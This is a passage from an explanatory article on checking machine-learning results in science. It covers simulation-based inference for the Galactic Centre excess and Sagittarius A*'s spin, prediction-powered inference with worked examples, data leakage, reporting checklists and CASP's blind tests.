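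The Model 1 result alone would suggest that the excess is mostly dark matter, whereas the Model 3 result alone would suggest that it is mostly pulsars. Noise in the Fermi data can't explain the difference, because every network analysed the same photons. The error bars are too small to cover the difference because each network calculates its uncertainty as if its own emission model were correct.

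Caron and colleagues consider Model 3 the most realistic, but they warn against assuming that the pulsar share would keep rising in a more complex model. When they gave a Model 3 network simulated skies with a differently built background, it overestimated the pulsars and underestimated the dark matter. If the real background differs from Model 3 in a similar way, the true pulsar share is lower than the Model 3 estimate of 0.79.

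Caron and colleagues then used a second kind of network to test whether the real sky resembled the simulations. They trained it to convert every simulated sky into a list of numbers close to a single target list, so a sky unlike the training examples should give a list further from the target. The real sky was clearly further from the target than the simulated Model 3 skies were, although images of pure noise were much further away. They conclude that the real sky lies outside all their models, but they plot the distances only for Model 3.

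The distance doesn't show what the simulations are missing or how much the missing parts change the pulsar share, so Caron and colleagues say they can't put a reliable error bar on their result.

### Later evidence on the excess

Most earlier studies of the graininess had ignored the photons' energies. List, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On the Energy Distribution of the Galactic Center Excess' Sources*, trained networks on simulated maps divided into ten energy bands. Their median estimate was roughly 200,000 sources, with more than 35,000 at 90% confidence, whereas a 2016 analysis without a neural network had implied about 200. That many faint sources would look almost the same as a smooth glow, and the networks could rule out a smooth origin for only 3% of the emission.

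This result would be expected from dark matter, so it supports the opposite conclusion from Caron's Model 3. It also depends on the background. When List and colleagues tested their network on simulated skies with a different background model, it tended to slightly underestimate the sources' brightness, a bias in the same direction as their main result. They estimate that errors in the background could reduce the required number of sources by about a factor of ten.

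In *Towards resolving the Galactic center GeV excess with millisecond-pulsar-like sources*, Malyshev (2025) instead studied sources that Fermi has detected individually but nobody has identified. Malyshev trained a classifier on identified sources, using properties such as brightness, spectrum and variability. With it, Malyshev estimated that about 610 of the 2,428 unidentified sources across the sky belong to a class made up mainly of millisecond pulsars. The ones within 10 degrees of the Galactic Centre could together produce about as much emission at a few GeV as some estimates of the excess.

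This classifier was trained on real sources instead of simulated ones, but it also has a distribution shift, because the unidentified sources it classifies differ from the identified ones it was trained on. In earlier tests, such classifiers were 3–10% less accurate on sources that astronomers identified later.

Malyshev's result is hard to reconcile with List's. List and colleagues masked only the sources in an older Fermi catalogue, so their maps should still have contained many of the sources detected since. If those sources caused most of the excess, the networks should have found fewer, brighter sources than they did, unless the networks attributed those sources to the Milky Way's disc.

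Finding the pulsars with other telescopes would depend much less on the gamma-ray background. *Discovery of two new millisecond pulsars towards the Galactic bulge* (2025) reports two, far too few to settle the question. The shape of the excess might also help, since pulsars should follow the stars in the Galaxy's central bulge. But in *A Quantitative Reconciliation of Conflicting Galactic Center Excess Inferences* (2026), Anwar, Pernica and colleagues found that the best-fitting shape depends mostly on the background model. Their preprint deserves limited weight because they are based at secondary schools and no other group has confirmed it yet, but the finding fits professional astronomers' long disagreement about the shape.

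### The spin of the Milky Way's black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a worldwide network of radio telescopes that has imaged Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope*, Janssen and colleagues (2025) used simulation-based inference to estimate how fast Sagittarius A* spins. They simulated hot, magnetised gas falling into black holes, calculated what the EHT would record, and trained neural networks to recover the properties of the black hole and the gas. They found a spin of about 0.8–0.9, on a scale from 0 (no spin) to 1 (the maximum under general relativity), and described it in a statement as "almost top speed".

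The networks' typical error was about 10% on simulated data they had not been trained on. To test the effect of instrument errors, Janssen and colleagues made 1,000 versions of the real data, each with different plausible errors, and combined the results. Further calibration steps made no visible difference.

The team also compared two networks that had performed equally well and differed only in how long they were trained. Both gave a high spin and an axis pointing roughly along the line of sight, but they gave different directions for the gas's circulation. The team chose between them using measurements from other instruments.

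These checks mostly concern errors in the data, not whether the simulations are realistic. The networks were less certain about the real data than about simulated data, and Janssen and colleagues conclude that the simulations lack some physics or don't cover enough combinations of parameters. For example, the simulated gas doesn't cool by emitting radiation, and its disc always starts out aligned with the black hole's equator.

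One of their side experiments shows that an estimate can look precise just because the simulations exclude the alternatives. Using only brightness data, without polarisation, a network could estimate the spin of simulated black holes to within about 10%. When the simulated black holes could also have an electric charge, the network could not recover any of the parameters reliably. The team thinks this is because charge and spin have similar effects on the data. Astrophysicists expect real black holes to have almost no charge, so this is not a strong objection to the spin result.

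Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on Sagittarius A*, was sympathetic to the project but thought that the relatively low quality of the EHT data could have biased the model in unexpected ways. "Artificial intelligence is not a miracle cure," he said in a Live Science article of the same title. The team's tests partly address his concern, but they cover only the kinds of error that the researchers knew how to simulate.

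Some evidence from other instruments also points to a high spin. Janssen and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of X-ray and radio data that found a spin of 0.9 ± 0.06, assuming that the black hole produces a narrow outflow. An earlier EHT analysis favoured a model with a spin of 0.94, but a parameter that controls electron temperature was very different in that model (160, compared with about 14 in the new analysis). Another study favoured a model in which the gas orbits against the black hole's spin, whereas Janssen and colleagues found that it orbits with the spin. Agreement on the spin is less convincing when the analyses disagree about the gas, because the EHT detects only the gas and researchers must infer the spin from it.

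### Coverage tests

A coverage test uses simulated skies kept out of training to check whether a network's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. If its 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time, the network is overconfident.

In *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025) used a similar test on networks that estimate cosmological parameters from the positions of galaxies. For each simulated galaxy catalogue, they drew 100 values from the network's posterior and recorded the true value's rank among them. Over many catalogues, every rank should be about equally common. If the true value is too often near the top or bottom, the posteriors are too narrow. The networks did well overall, though their uncertainties for the density of matter were slightly too wide.

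The main limitation is that the test skies come from the same simulator as the training skies, so this is another held-out test. Caron and colleagues trained a network on skies from one simulator, Model 1, and tested it on skies from another, Model 2. Its estimates were biased, and many of its error bars were too small.

A network can also pass a coverage test without learning anything from the images. If it always returns the prior, its 90% intervals will contain the true value 90% of the time, because researchers drew the true values from that same prior. Coverage is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how narrow the intervals are.

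### Reweighting with an exact likelihood

In gravitational-wave astronomy, researchers can often correct a network's posterior directly. They have a formula for the signal from two merging black holes and a good statistical description of the detector's noise, so they can calculate the likelihood. This takes too long to do for every possible combination of parameters, so a network first proposes likely ones. Each proposal θ then gets the weight

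w = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / q(θ)

where q(θ) is the probability density that the network gave it. Proposals that the network favoured too strongly get less weight, and those it neglected get more.

Suppose a network draws 1,000 samples, 800 for explanation A and 200 for explanation B, but the two are equally probable under the exact calculation. Each A sample then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each B sample gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so both groups have a total weight of 500. Uneven weights make the samples less informative, however. The effective number of samples is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 640 instead of 1,000. A very low effective number is a sign that the network's proposals were poor.

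Reweighting can't recover an explanation that the network never sampled. If the network had drawn no samples for B, all the remaining weights would be equal and the effective number of samples would look perfect. The likelihood is also only as accurate as the formulas for the signal and the noise. Researchers can't use reweighting for problems like the Galactic Centre excess, where they use simulation-based inference because they can't calculate the full likelihood.

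### Error limits for emulators

An emulator is a fast learned substitute for a slow simulation. It predicts what the simulation would produce for given parameter values, and researchers compare that prediction with the data using an ordinary likelihood. Learned force fields similarly substitute for quantum calculations.

Bevins, Gessey-Jones and Handley (2025), in *On the accuracy of posterior recovery with neural network emulators*, worked out how accurate an emulator needs to be. They measure the damage by D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior from the emulator and the one from the full simulation. D is zero if the two are identical. They found that

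D ≤ (N/2) × (r/σ)²

where N is the number of data points, r is the emulator's typical error and σ is the noise in each data point. To keep D below 1 with 100 data points, the emulator's error must be less than about 14% of the noise. With 10,000 data points, it must be less than 1.4%, because more data make the posterior narrower and the same error matters more.

Keeping D below 1 is a fairly loose standard. If the two posteriors have the same width, a parameter's estimate can still shift by up to 1.4 standard deviations.

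The derivation assumes that noise is Gaussian and independent between data points, that the simulation responds almost linearly to small changes in the parameters, and that the emulator's error changes slowly. Using an average for r can also hide large errors in some cases. The emulator that Bevins and colleagues tested had an average error of about 1 millikelvin but a worst error of 26 millikelvin.

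The emulator predicts a faint radio signal from hydrogen in the early universe, which astronomers hope to use to study the first stars. In 2023, Dorigo Jones and colleagues reported that emulating this signal could bias the results even when the average error was only 5% of the noise. Bevins, who had led the work of developing the emulator software, repeated part of the analysis with Gessey-Jones and Handley. They found good agreement even when the error was about 20% of the noise.

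The formula didn't guarantee that agreement, since its upper limit on D was 9.6 in this case. The measured D was 0.25, but its uncertainty extended up to 4.7. Better evidence for the agreement is that no parameter's average shifted by more than 0.69 standard deviations. The two studies are hard to compare because Dorigo Jones and colleagues switched off two recommended steps for preparing the training data and also fitted simulated counts of galaxies at different brightnesses.

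The formula does not include any error in the simulation itself. An emulator inherits any such error, just as a learned force field inherits the errors of DFT.

### Simulations that don't match the real galaxies

A simulator is misspecified if no choice of parameters makes it produce data as the real universe does. All cosmological simulators are misspecified to some extent, so researchers need to know whether the mismatch affects their results. Pierre and colleagues studied this problem in SimBIG, a project that estimates cosmological parameters from a survey of more than 100,000 galaxies. An earlier SimBIG analysis had summarised the galaxies' positions in 3,677 numbers and trained networks on 20,000 simulated catalogues.

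In that analysis, the networks had given biased estimates of σ8, a measure of how clumped matter is, when researchers tested them on catalogues from two other simulators. Networks that performed about equally well on simulated data had also given clearly different answers for the real galaxies. This suggests that the real data lay outside the range of the training data, where training had not constrained their predictions to agree.

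Pierre and colleagues dealt with these problems in two steps. They first compared catalogues from two simulators with the same cosmological parameters and discarded every summary number whose average differed between the two by more than one standard deviation; some differed by as much as 12. This removed just under half of the numbers, mostly ones describing small scales, where simulations are least reliable.

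They then trained a network to transform the remaining numbers so that the real galaxies would look more like the simulated ones. The training minimised

(error in the estimated parameters) + λ × (distance between real and simulated data)

If λ is too small, the real data stay outside the simulated range, but if it is too large, the transformation discards almost all the information and the network returns the prior. Pierre and colleagues chose the smallest λ at which different networks began to agree about the real galaxies.

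After both steps, the bias in σ8 largely disappeared, even for a third simulator that the team had not used to choose the summary numbers or train the networks. The estimates for the real galaxies shifted noticeably, giving σ8 = 0.80 ± 0.02.

The result for the third simulator is the strongest evidence that the method works. The agreement between networks on the real galaxies is weaker evidence, because the team had chosen λ to produce it. Pierre and colleagues also warn that the transformation can pull the real data towards the middle of the simulated data, which could bias the estimates. And if all three simulators leave out the same physics, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

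## Correcting statistics that use predicted data

In many fields, researchers can measure the true answer for at least some of the cases a model predicts, which astronomers can't do for the Galactic Centre or a distant black hole. Prediction-powered inference uses those few measurements to correct an average, or another statistic, computed from a much larger number of predictions. If the measured cases are representative, the corrected statistic's error bar is valid even when the model is poor. The method corrects only the statistic, so it doesn't show which entries in a database are wrong.

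### Why an accurate model can give a wrong average

Suppose 30% of galaxies have spiral arms. A classifier finds 95% of the spirals but also labels 10% of the other galaxies as spirals. For every 1,000 galaxies, its average results are:

| | Classified as spiral | Classified as other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Other | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 355 | 645 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels 91.5% of the galaxies correctly, but it gives the share of spirals as 35.5% instead of 30%, because the false spirals outnumber the missed ones. A classifier that missed 60 spirals and added 60 false ones would be only 88% accurate but would give the correct share. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the two kinds of error balance, which determines whether the average is right.

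An astronomer who runs the first classifier on 100,000 galaxies and treats its output as data will report 35.5% ± 0.3 percentage points, which excludes the truth. (The error bars in this example are 95% intervals.)

Salerno traces all such failures to bias and variance. The shift from 30% to 35.5% is bias. The ±0.3 understates the variance because it covers only chance differences in which galaxies were sampled. It leaves out uncertainty about the classifier, which might have given 34% or 37% if astronomers had fitted it to different images. In KiDS-1000, for example, retraining the redshift maps moved S8 by up to about half its uncertainty.

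### The correction for an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with two random samples from the same population. For n labelled items, researchers know both the model's prediction f and the true value Y. For N unlabelled items, usually far more, they have only the prediction. The corrected estimate is

(average of f over the N unlabelled items) + (average of Y − f over the n labelled items)

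The first average contains the model's bias, and the second estimates and removes that bias. In expectation, the first equals E[f] and the second equals E[Y] − E[f], so their expected sum is the true mean, E[Y], however bad the model is.

The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. When N is very large, the first term of the variance is close to zero. The interval's width then depends on the number of labels and on how much the model's errors vary.

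For the spiral galaxies, Y − f is +1 for each missed spiral (1.5% of galaxies), −1 for each false one (7%) and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.015 − 0.070 = −0.055, which cancels the 5.5-point bias, and its variance is 0.085 − 0.055² ≈ 0.082. The variance of f is 0.355 × 0.645 ≈ 0.229. With 1,000 labelled galaxies and 100,000 unlabelled ones,

variance = 0.229/100,000 + 0.082/1,000 ≈ 0.000084

and 1.96 × √0.000084 ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

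| Method | Average estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions treated as true | 35.5% | ±0.3 points |
| 1,000 labels alone | 30% | ±2.8 points |
| Predictions corrected with 1,000 labels | 30% | ±1.8 points |

The corrected interval is six times as wide as the uncorrected one, but on average it is centred on the right value. To get ±1.8 points from labels alone, astronomers would need about 2,500 labelled galaxies. Adding another 900,000 unlabelled galaxies would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

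The formula, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator, is older than machine learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and many other statistics, without assuming anything about how the model works.

### Tests on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on seven problems where they knew the true labels. In most of them, they hid all but a random sample of the labels and compared the resulting intervals with the answer from the full data.

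One problem used Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classified images of galaxies. The interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true share of spirals. The corrected intervals were valid and consistently much narrower than those from labels alone. The researchers also counted how many labels each method needed to reach a conclusion reliably:

| Conclusion | Labels needed with corrected predictions | Labels needed without predictions |
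|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of galaxies are spirals | 189 | 449 |
| Phosphorylated parts of proteins are more often disordered | 316 | 799 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| Median activity of a yeast gene exceeds a set level | 764 | 900 |
| The link between income and private health insurance exceeds a set strength | 5,569 | 6,653 |

The saving ranges from about 15% to 60% of the labels. In all seven problems, the interval computed from uncorrected predictions did not contain the true value. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose the problems to demonstrate their method, so this failure rate isn't typical, but scientists might well have trusted the models.

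### Phosphorylation and disordered proteins

The phosphorylation problem came from a 2022 study in which Bludau and colleagues used AlphaFold's structures to predict which parts of proteins are disordered, then tested whether phosphorylation and other chemical modifications are more common there. They treated the predictions for hundreds of thousands of residues as data. Measured labels existed for some residues, but according to *Toward Trustworthy Scientific Inquiry and Design with Machine Learning* (Wong-Fannjiang, 2023), Bludau and colleagues left them out to avoid dealing with conflicts between labels and predictions.

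The study expressed the association as an odds ratio. If 20% of phosphorylated residues are disordered, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If one in nine of the other residues is disordered, the odds are 1 to 8, or 0.125. The odds ratio is then 2, and a ratio of 1 would mean no association. The odds ratio depends on only two averages, the disordered share of each group, so Angelopoulos and colleagues could correct each average separately and then combine the two confidence intervals.

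They found that the uncorrected interval was far too narrow and the odds ratio too high, but showed the intervals only in a graph. Salerno's tutorial *Proteomics with AlphaFold* gives numbers for a similar analysis of 10,802 residues, 500 of them labelled:

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,802 true labels | 2.13 | 1.92–2.37 |
| Predictions treated as true | 2.72 | 2.41–3.07 |
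| 500 labels alone | 2.07 | 1.29–3.37 |
| Predictions corrected with 500 labels | 2.27 | 1.64–3.15 |

The uncorrected analysis gets the direction right but exaggerates the strength, and its interval doesn't overlap the one from the full set of true labels. The corrected interval contains the true-label value of 2.13 and is about a quarter narrower than the interval from labels alone. The estimate from labels alone is closer to 2.13 than the corrected estimate, but a single random choice of 500 labels is weak evidence about which method is more accurate.

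Prediction errors can strengthen an association, although researchers sometimes assume they can only weaken it. They weaken it if they are equally common in both groups, because they then blur the difference between the groups. Here the odds ratio rose, so the error rates must have differed between phosphorylated and other residues. High overall accuracy would not rule out such a difference.

The uncorrected odds ratio also depended on an arbitrary cut-off. The tutorial counted a residue as disordered if its predicted probability of disorder was above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.2 would have given an odds ratio of 2.24, close to the value from the true labels, while a cut-off of 0.8 would have given 2.91. Without labels, a researcher cannot tell which cut-off is best.

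The correction can also provide evidence of an association when the labels alone are inconclusive. Wong-Fannjiang's thesis gives an example with 571 labels in which the corrected 90% interval for the odds ratio excluded 1, but the interval from the labels alone did not.

### When the correction fails

The labelled items must be representative of the unlabelled ones. Suppose astronomers label only bright galaxies, and the share of spirals among them is also 30%. The classifier again misses 5% of the spirals, but because bright galaxies are easy to classify, it mislabels only 2% of the non-spirals. The errors in the labelled sample almost cancel, so the correction is only +0.1 points. The "corrected" estimate for the whole survey is 35.6% ± 1.1 points. This is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate, and its interval is narrower than a proper correction would give.

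This condition is hard to meet in many of the fields where scientists most want predictions. Spectrographs often fail on faint galaxies, so KiDS could not simply measure the redshifts of a random sample. Chemists can't make a random sample of GNoME's crystals either, because they may not know how to make many of them.

The labels must also be correct. If the volunteers overlook the faint arms of one spiral in ten, the corrected estimate converges to 27%, the share they would have reported if they had labeled the whole survey.

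Finally, the basic method requires researchers to train the model on data outside the labelled sample. A model usually does better on items it was trained on, so if those items also serve as the labelled sample, its errors look too small and the correction is too weak.

The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can allow for two kinds of distribution shift. In the first, the mix of inputs differs between the labelled and unlabelled data, but the relationship between inputs and true values stays the same. Researchers can then give more weight to the kinds of items that are underrepresented in the labelled sample. In the second, only the proportions of the categories change. The team corrected for this kind of shift when counting plankton in underwater images from 2014, using labelled images from 2013, when plankton made up a different share. The corrected interval contained the true count,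 unlike the uncorrected one. Real shifts often combine several kinds of change, and the 2023 paper does not solve that problem.

### When predictions add nothing

Even with a perfect labelled sample, the predictions may not help. If N is very large, the corrected interval is narrower than the one from labels alone only when

Var(Y − f) < Var(Y)

The correction narrows the interval only if the model's errors vary less than the true values do. A classifier that finds 70% of spirals and mislabels 30% of the other galaxies fails this test, since its errors have a variance of 0.286 and the true values have a variance of 0.21. With 1,000 labels, the corrected estimate is still right on average, but its interval is ±3.3 percentage points, compared with ±2.8 for the labels alone, so the astronomer would do better to ignore the classifier.

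The gain also disappears if there aren't many more unlabelled items than labelled ones, because Var(f)/N is then no longer small.

PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, mostly solves the problem of weak predictions. They first posted it in 2023, and a journal published it in 2026. It multiplies every prediction by a number λ:

(average of λf over the unlabelled items) + (average of Y − λf over the labelled items)

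Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels. When N is very large, the best value is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which researchers can estimate from the data (Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis, 2025, *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference*). For the weak classifier above, λ is about 0.34, and the interval narrows from ±3.3 to ±2.6 points, slightly narrower than with labels alone.

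With large samples, PPI++ estimates are at least as precise as estimates from the labels alone. This is less certain with only a few dozen labels, because the estimate of λ is noisy.

### Local corrections and planning

The original method and PPI++ both apply one correction to the whole dataset, but models are usually more reliable on some items than on others. Suppose half of all galaxies are blurred and the classifier makes all its errors on those, so it overestimates the share of spirals among them by 11 points. If 540 of the 1,000 labelled galaxies happen to be blurred instead of 500, a single correction would typically subtract 5.9 points instead of 5.5. An astronomer can remove this source of chance error by correcting blurred and sharp galaxies separately and weighting the two corrections by each group's share of the 100,000 unlabelled galaxies.

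Kher and colleagues automate this with a decision tree that divides the data into groups and calculates a correction for each. On six datasets, including Galaxy Zoo 2 and the phosphorylation data, their intervals were 4–20% narrower than those from PPI++. Researchers would otherwise need about 56% more labels to get a 20% reduction, but only about 9% more to get a 4% reduction.

They propose a second method for cases where the model's error changes smoothly from one item to the next, with no random noise. Few laboratory measurements are that free of noise. The method estimates the error on unlabelled items by interpolating between labelled ones. The part of the variance that depends on the labels can then shrink in proportion to 1/n⁴ instead of 1/n, where n is the number of labels, so doubling n could cut it by a factor of 16 instead of 2.

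Another recent extension, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), proves that using predictions for only part of the data can give a more precise result than using all the predictions. That part is hard to choose in practice because the ideal choice depends on the true values.

Researchers can also plan how many labels they need before they start. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for this calculation. In the spiral example, the variance formula shows that an interval of ±1 point requires about 3,450 labelled galaxies with the original classifier's predictions, or about 8,070 without them.

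### Generated data used as measurements

All these methods use predictions about real items. Generative models can also produce data for items that don't exist, such as gene measurements from an imaginary patient. Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, warned that such data could create the appearance of an effect that doesn't exist or hide one that does. The August ScienceAlert article reports on an opinion paper by the computational biologist Thomas Burger (*Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, 2026). Omics is the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules.

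Burger argues that generative models carry a risk that ordinary predictive models don't. A predictive model is meant to output the most likely value, but a generative model has to reproduce the full variety of real data, including unusual cases, and no clear boundary separates an unusual but realistic result from an impossible one. Most people would notice a hand with six fingers in a generated image, but even an expert could miss the equivalent error in a table of gene measurements.

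The risk depends on how researchers use the output. Burger considers generated hypotheses fairly safe because researchers still test them, as with the candidate lists discussed earlier. Generated data that replace an experiment are more dangerous because they become part of the evidence.

For example, suppose a drug has no effect on the level of a protein. Researchers measure the protein in 100 treated patients and compare them with 100 generated controls. The level has a standard deviation of 10 units between people, and the generated values are on average 3 units too low. The expected difference between the groups is then 3 units, with a standard error of √(10²/100 + 10²/100) ≈ 1.4. More than half of such experiments would falsely show a statistically significant effect.

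Burger thinks researchers can limit the risk by generating only controls or other data in which no effect should appear. If the model hallucinates too much, these data vary more, so researchers are more likely to miss a real effect than to report a false one. If the generated controls in the example had the right average but three times the normal spread, researchers would miss a real effect of 5 units about two times in three. This argument applies to extra variation but not to a shift in the average. Burger acknowledges that the argument assumes the generated data are not obviously biased, but the 3-unit bias in the example is less than a third of the normal variation between people and would be easy to overlook.

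Burger told Öz that the more common problem is real data that generative software has altered during processing. Öz cites AlphaFold 3, whose developers reported that it can produce "hallucinated structures" in disordered regions, although low confidence scores can reveal them. Anyone who used those structures to identify disorder, as in the phosphorylation study, could mistake disordered residues for folded ones. Burger's paper is an argument about risks and doesn't measure how often generated data have led to false findings.

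Prediction-powered inference can help when a generative model fills in missing measurements. Researchers can hide some values they have already measured, let the model fill them in, and use the differences to correct their results, as long as the hidden values are representative of the missing ones. But when the model generates an entire patient, there is no true value to compare with the generated one. Researchers could measure some real controls and adjust the average of the generated controls to match, but the result would be the average of the real controls, so the generated data would add nothing.

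## Leakage checks, reporting checklists and blind tests

Prediction-powered inference corrects a statistic after a model has made its predictions. Other remedies aim to expose a flawed model before anyone relies on it. Researchers can check their tests for leakage, report their methods against a checklist, or run the model on problems whose answers nobody has seen yet.

### How common leakage is

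Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers in which researchers looked for errors in their own field's machine-learning studies. The papers came from 17 fields, including medicine, satellite imaging and software engineering, and all of them reported leakage. Together they identified 294 affected studies. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies.

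These totals don't show how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that documented failures, so their list leaves out fields that nobody has examined and reviews that found nothing wrong. They call the total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the published text but not the code. Where the longer list gives the number of studies examined, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in the review of satellite imaging. One review of legal studies accounts for 156 of the 648. An affected study may still have reached a correct conclusion, since leakage only shows that its evidence is weaker than it looked.

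Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. They use the word more broadly than most earlier researchers did, also applying it when a test set doesn't represent the cases a study makes claims about.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers test a model on the data they fitted it to |
| Joint processing of training and test data | Researchers fill in missing values using the whole dataset |
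| Joint selection of variables | Researchers pick the most informative variables before splitting the data |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate variables | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Testing on the past | The test set contains data from before the training period |
| Dependent samples | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
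| Unrepresentative test set | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are the hardest to classify |

Some of these are textbook mistakes, but others are hard for even careful researchers to avoid, because they may not know which of their samples are related.

### Civil-war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars from variables such as national income and type of government, to find out how much leakage can change a conclusion. Several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method that calculates a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs.

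Of the 124 papers they found, 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset whose missing values were already filled in, and one had used variables that stood in for the outcome.

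Filling in missing values can leak the outcome into a model's inputs. Suppose national income is missing for 100 country-years, ten of which saw a war begin. A program estimates the missing incomes from every other column, including the one that records wars. Countries that went to war tend to be poorer in the rest of the data, so the program enters $1,000 for the ten war years and $3,000 for the other 90. A model that predicts war when income is below $2,000 then classifies all 100 correctly, even though the actual incomes are unknown.

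When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, measured as the probability of ranking a randomly chosen war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Leakage had inflated the scores of both simple and complex models, but it had inflated those of the complex models more.

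### Model info sheets and REFORMS

Nobody could have found those four errors by reading the papers, according to Princeton University's page. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that authors publish a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions about leakage. To complete it, authors must argue that the test data played no part in building the model, that every variable is legitimate, and that the test set represents the cases their claim is about. Most papers in machine-learning-based science make none of these arguments explicitly.

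The sheet might have exposed one of the two errors in the retracted cancer study, because the researchers would have had to state that they transformed the training and test samples together. It would not have revealed the other error, human DNA in the bacterial genomes, because they didn't know about it.

Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have caught the leakage in all four civil-war papers. That is weak evidence, since they designed the questions and already knew the errors. The original authors might have given wrong answers in good faith, and reviewers can't check the answers without the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this problem and say that subtle leakage could also go unnoticed in fields where authors and reviewers know little about machine learning.

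Info sheets also cover only leakage. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers compared models without testing for statistical significance or estimating uncertainty. One of them, whose test set had only 11 outbreaks of war, reported a score of 0.85 on the ranking scale. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score, and the model was not significantly better than its competitors.

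REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published in 2024, covers more of these problems. Its 32 questions concern the whole study, from goals and data to code, metrics and limitations. Authors have to name the population their claim is about, justify their baselines, report uncertainty and say where they don't expect the findings to hold.

For the enzyme model DeepECtransformer, such a checklist would have let readers see that the claim was about unstudied *E. coli* proteins, while the test used a random sample of enzymes that software had mostly labelled. But a checklist could not have replaced the experts who recognised that the prediction for YciO was wrong or those who reinterpreted A-Lab's X-ray patterns.

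Nobody seems to have measured how many authors use REFORMS or whether it reduces errors. Some journals have adopted other checklists, including all the journals of JMIR Publications, a digital health research publisher, which use the one described in *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*. Authors may rarely use checklists when they are voluntary. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which introduces a checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites a review of 216 such studies, 211 of which mentioned no reporting standard.

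### Harder splits and simple baselines

A checklist records how researchers tested a model, but a better test can change the result. The easiest way to improve a test is to split the data differently. Splitting by date, as in the perovskite study, simulates predicting future data. Splitting by source shows whether a model works on data from other sources. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that worked on one hospital's X-rays but not on another's because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently.

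Splitting a dataset by similarity keeps related items together, in either the training set or the test set. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 proteins in 100 families of ten, and a researcher picks 200 at random for testing. The chance that a given test protein has no relative in the training set is less than one in a million. If the researcher instead holds out 20 whole families, none of the 200 test proteins has a relative in the training set.

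The stricter split makes the score less precise. If the model tends to get whole families right or wrong, the test has closer to 20 than to 200 independent cases, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points instead of 3. Researchers also have to decide what counts as similar, and a limit on sequence identity can be too loose, as it was in the drug-binding benchmarks.

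Comparing a complex model with a simple baseline takes almost no effort and shows whether the model has learned anything beyond the obvious. For AlphaFold 3, copying the pose of the most similar known ligand was a revealing baseline. But a baseline can't make up for a leaky test. All four of the flawed civil-war papers compared their models with logistic regression, and leakage made the comparisons misleading.

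### How CASP keeps its answers hidden

With any existing dataset, researchers can see the answers while they build their model. They may adjust the model until its test score improves, even without meaning to. A blind contest prevents this by having someone else withhold the answers.

CASP, the protein-structure contest that established AlphaFold's accuracy, has taken place every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for structures they are about to solve or publish. They release only the sequences, and competitors submit their predictions before the measured coordinates become public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. According to CASP (2026), assessors can't compete in the categories they judge, and competitors may not contact them directly. For complexes of several protein chains, competitors first predict the structure without knowing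 how many copies of each chain it contains. The organisers reveal the numbers in a second round, which helps separate errors in counting the chains from errors in arranging them.

The organisers assess the complexes jointly with CAPRI, a sister contest for protein interactions, which gives two independent views of the results (Kryshtafovych, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

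The 2024 round, CASP16, drew more than 120,000 predictions from over 100 groups. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the folds of single protein domains were "nearly solved", with no fold missed. Protein complexes were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of them were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to their targets, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. For RNA and DNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly when no related structure was known. The organisers concluded that progress might have plateaued.

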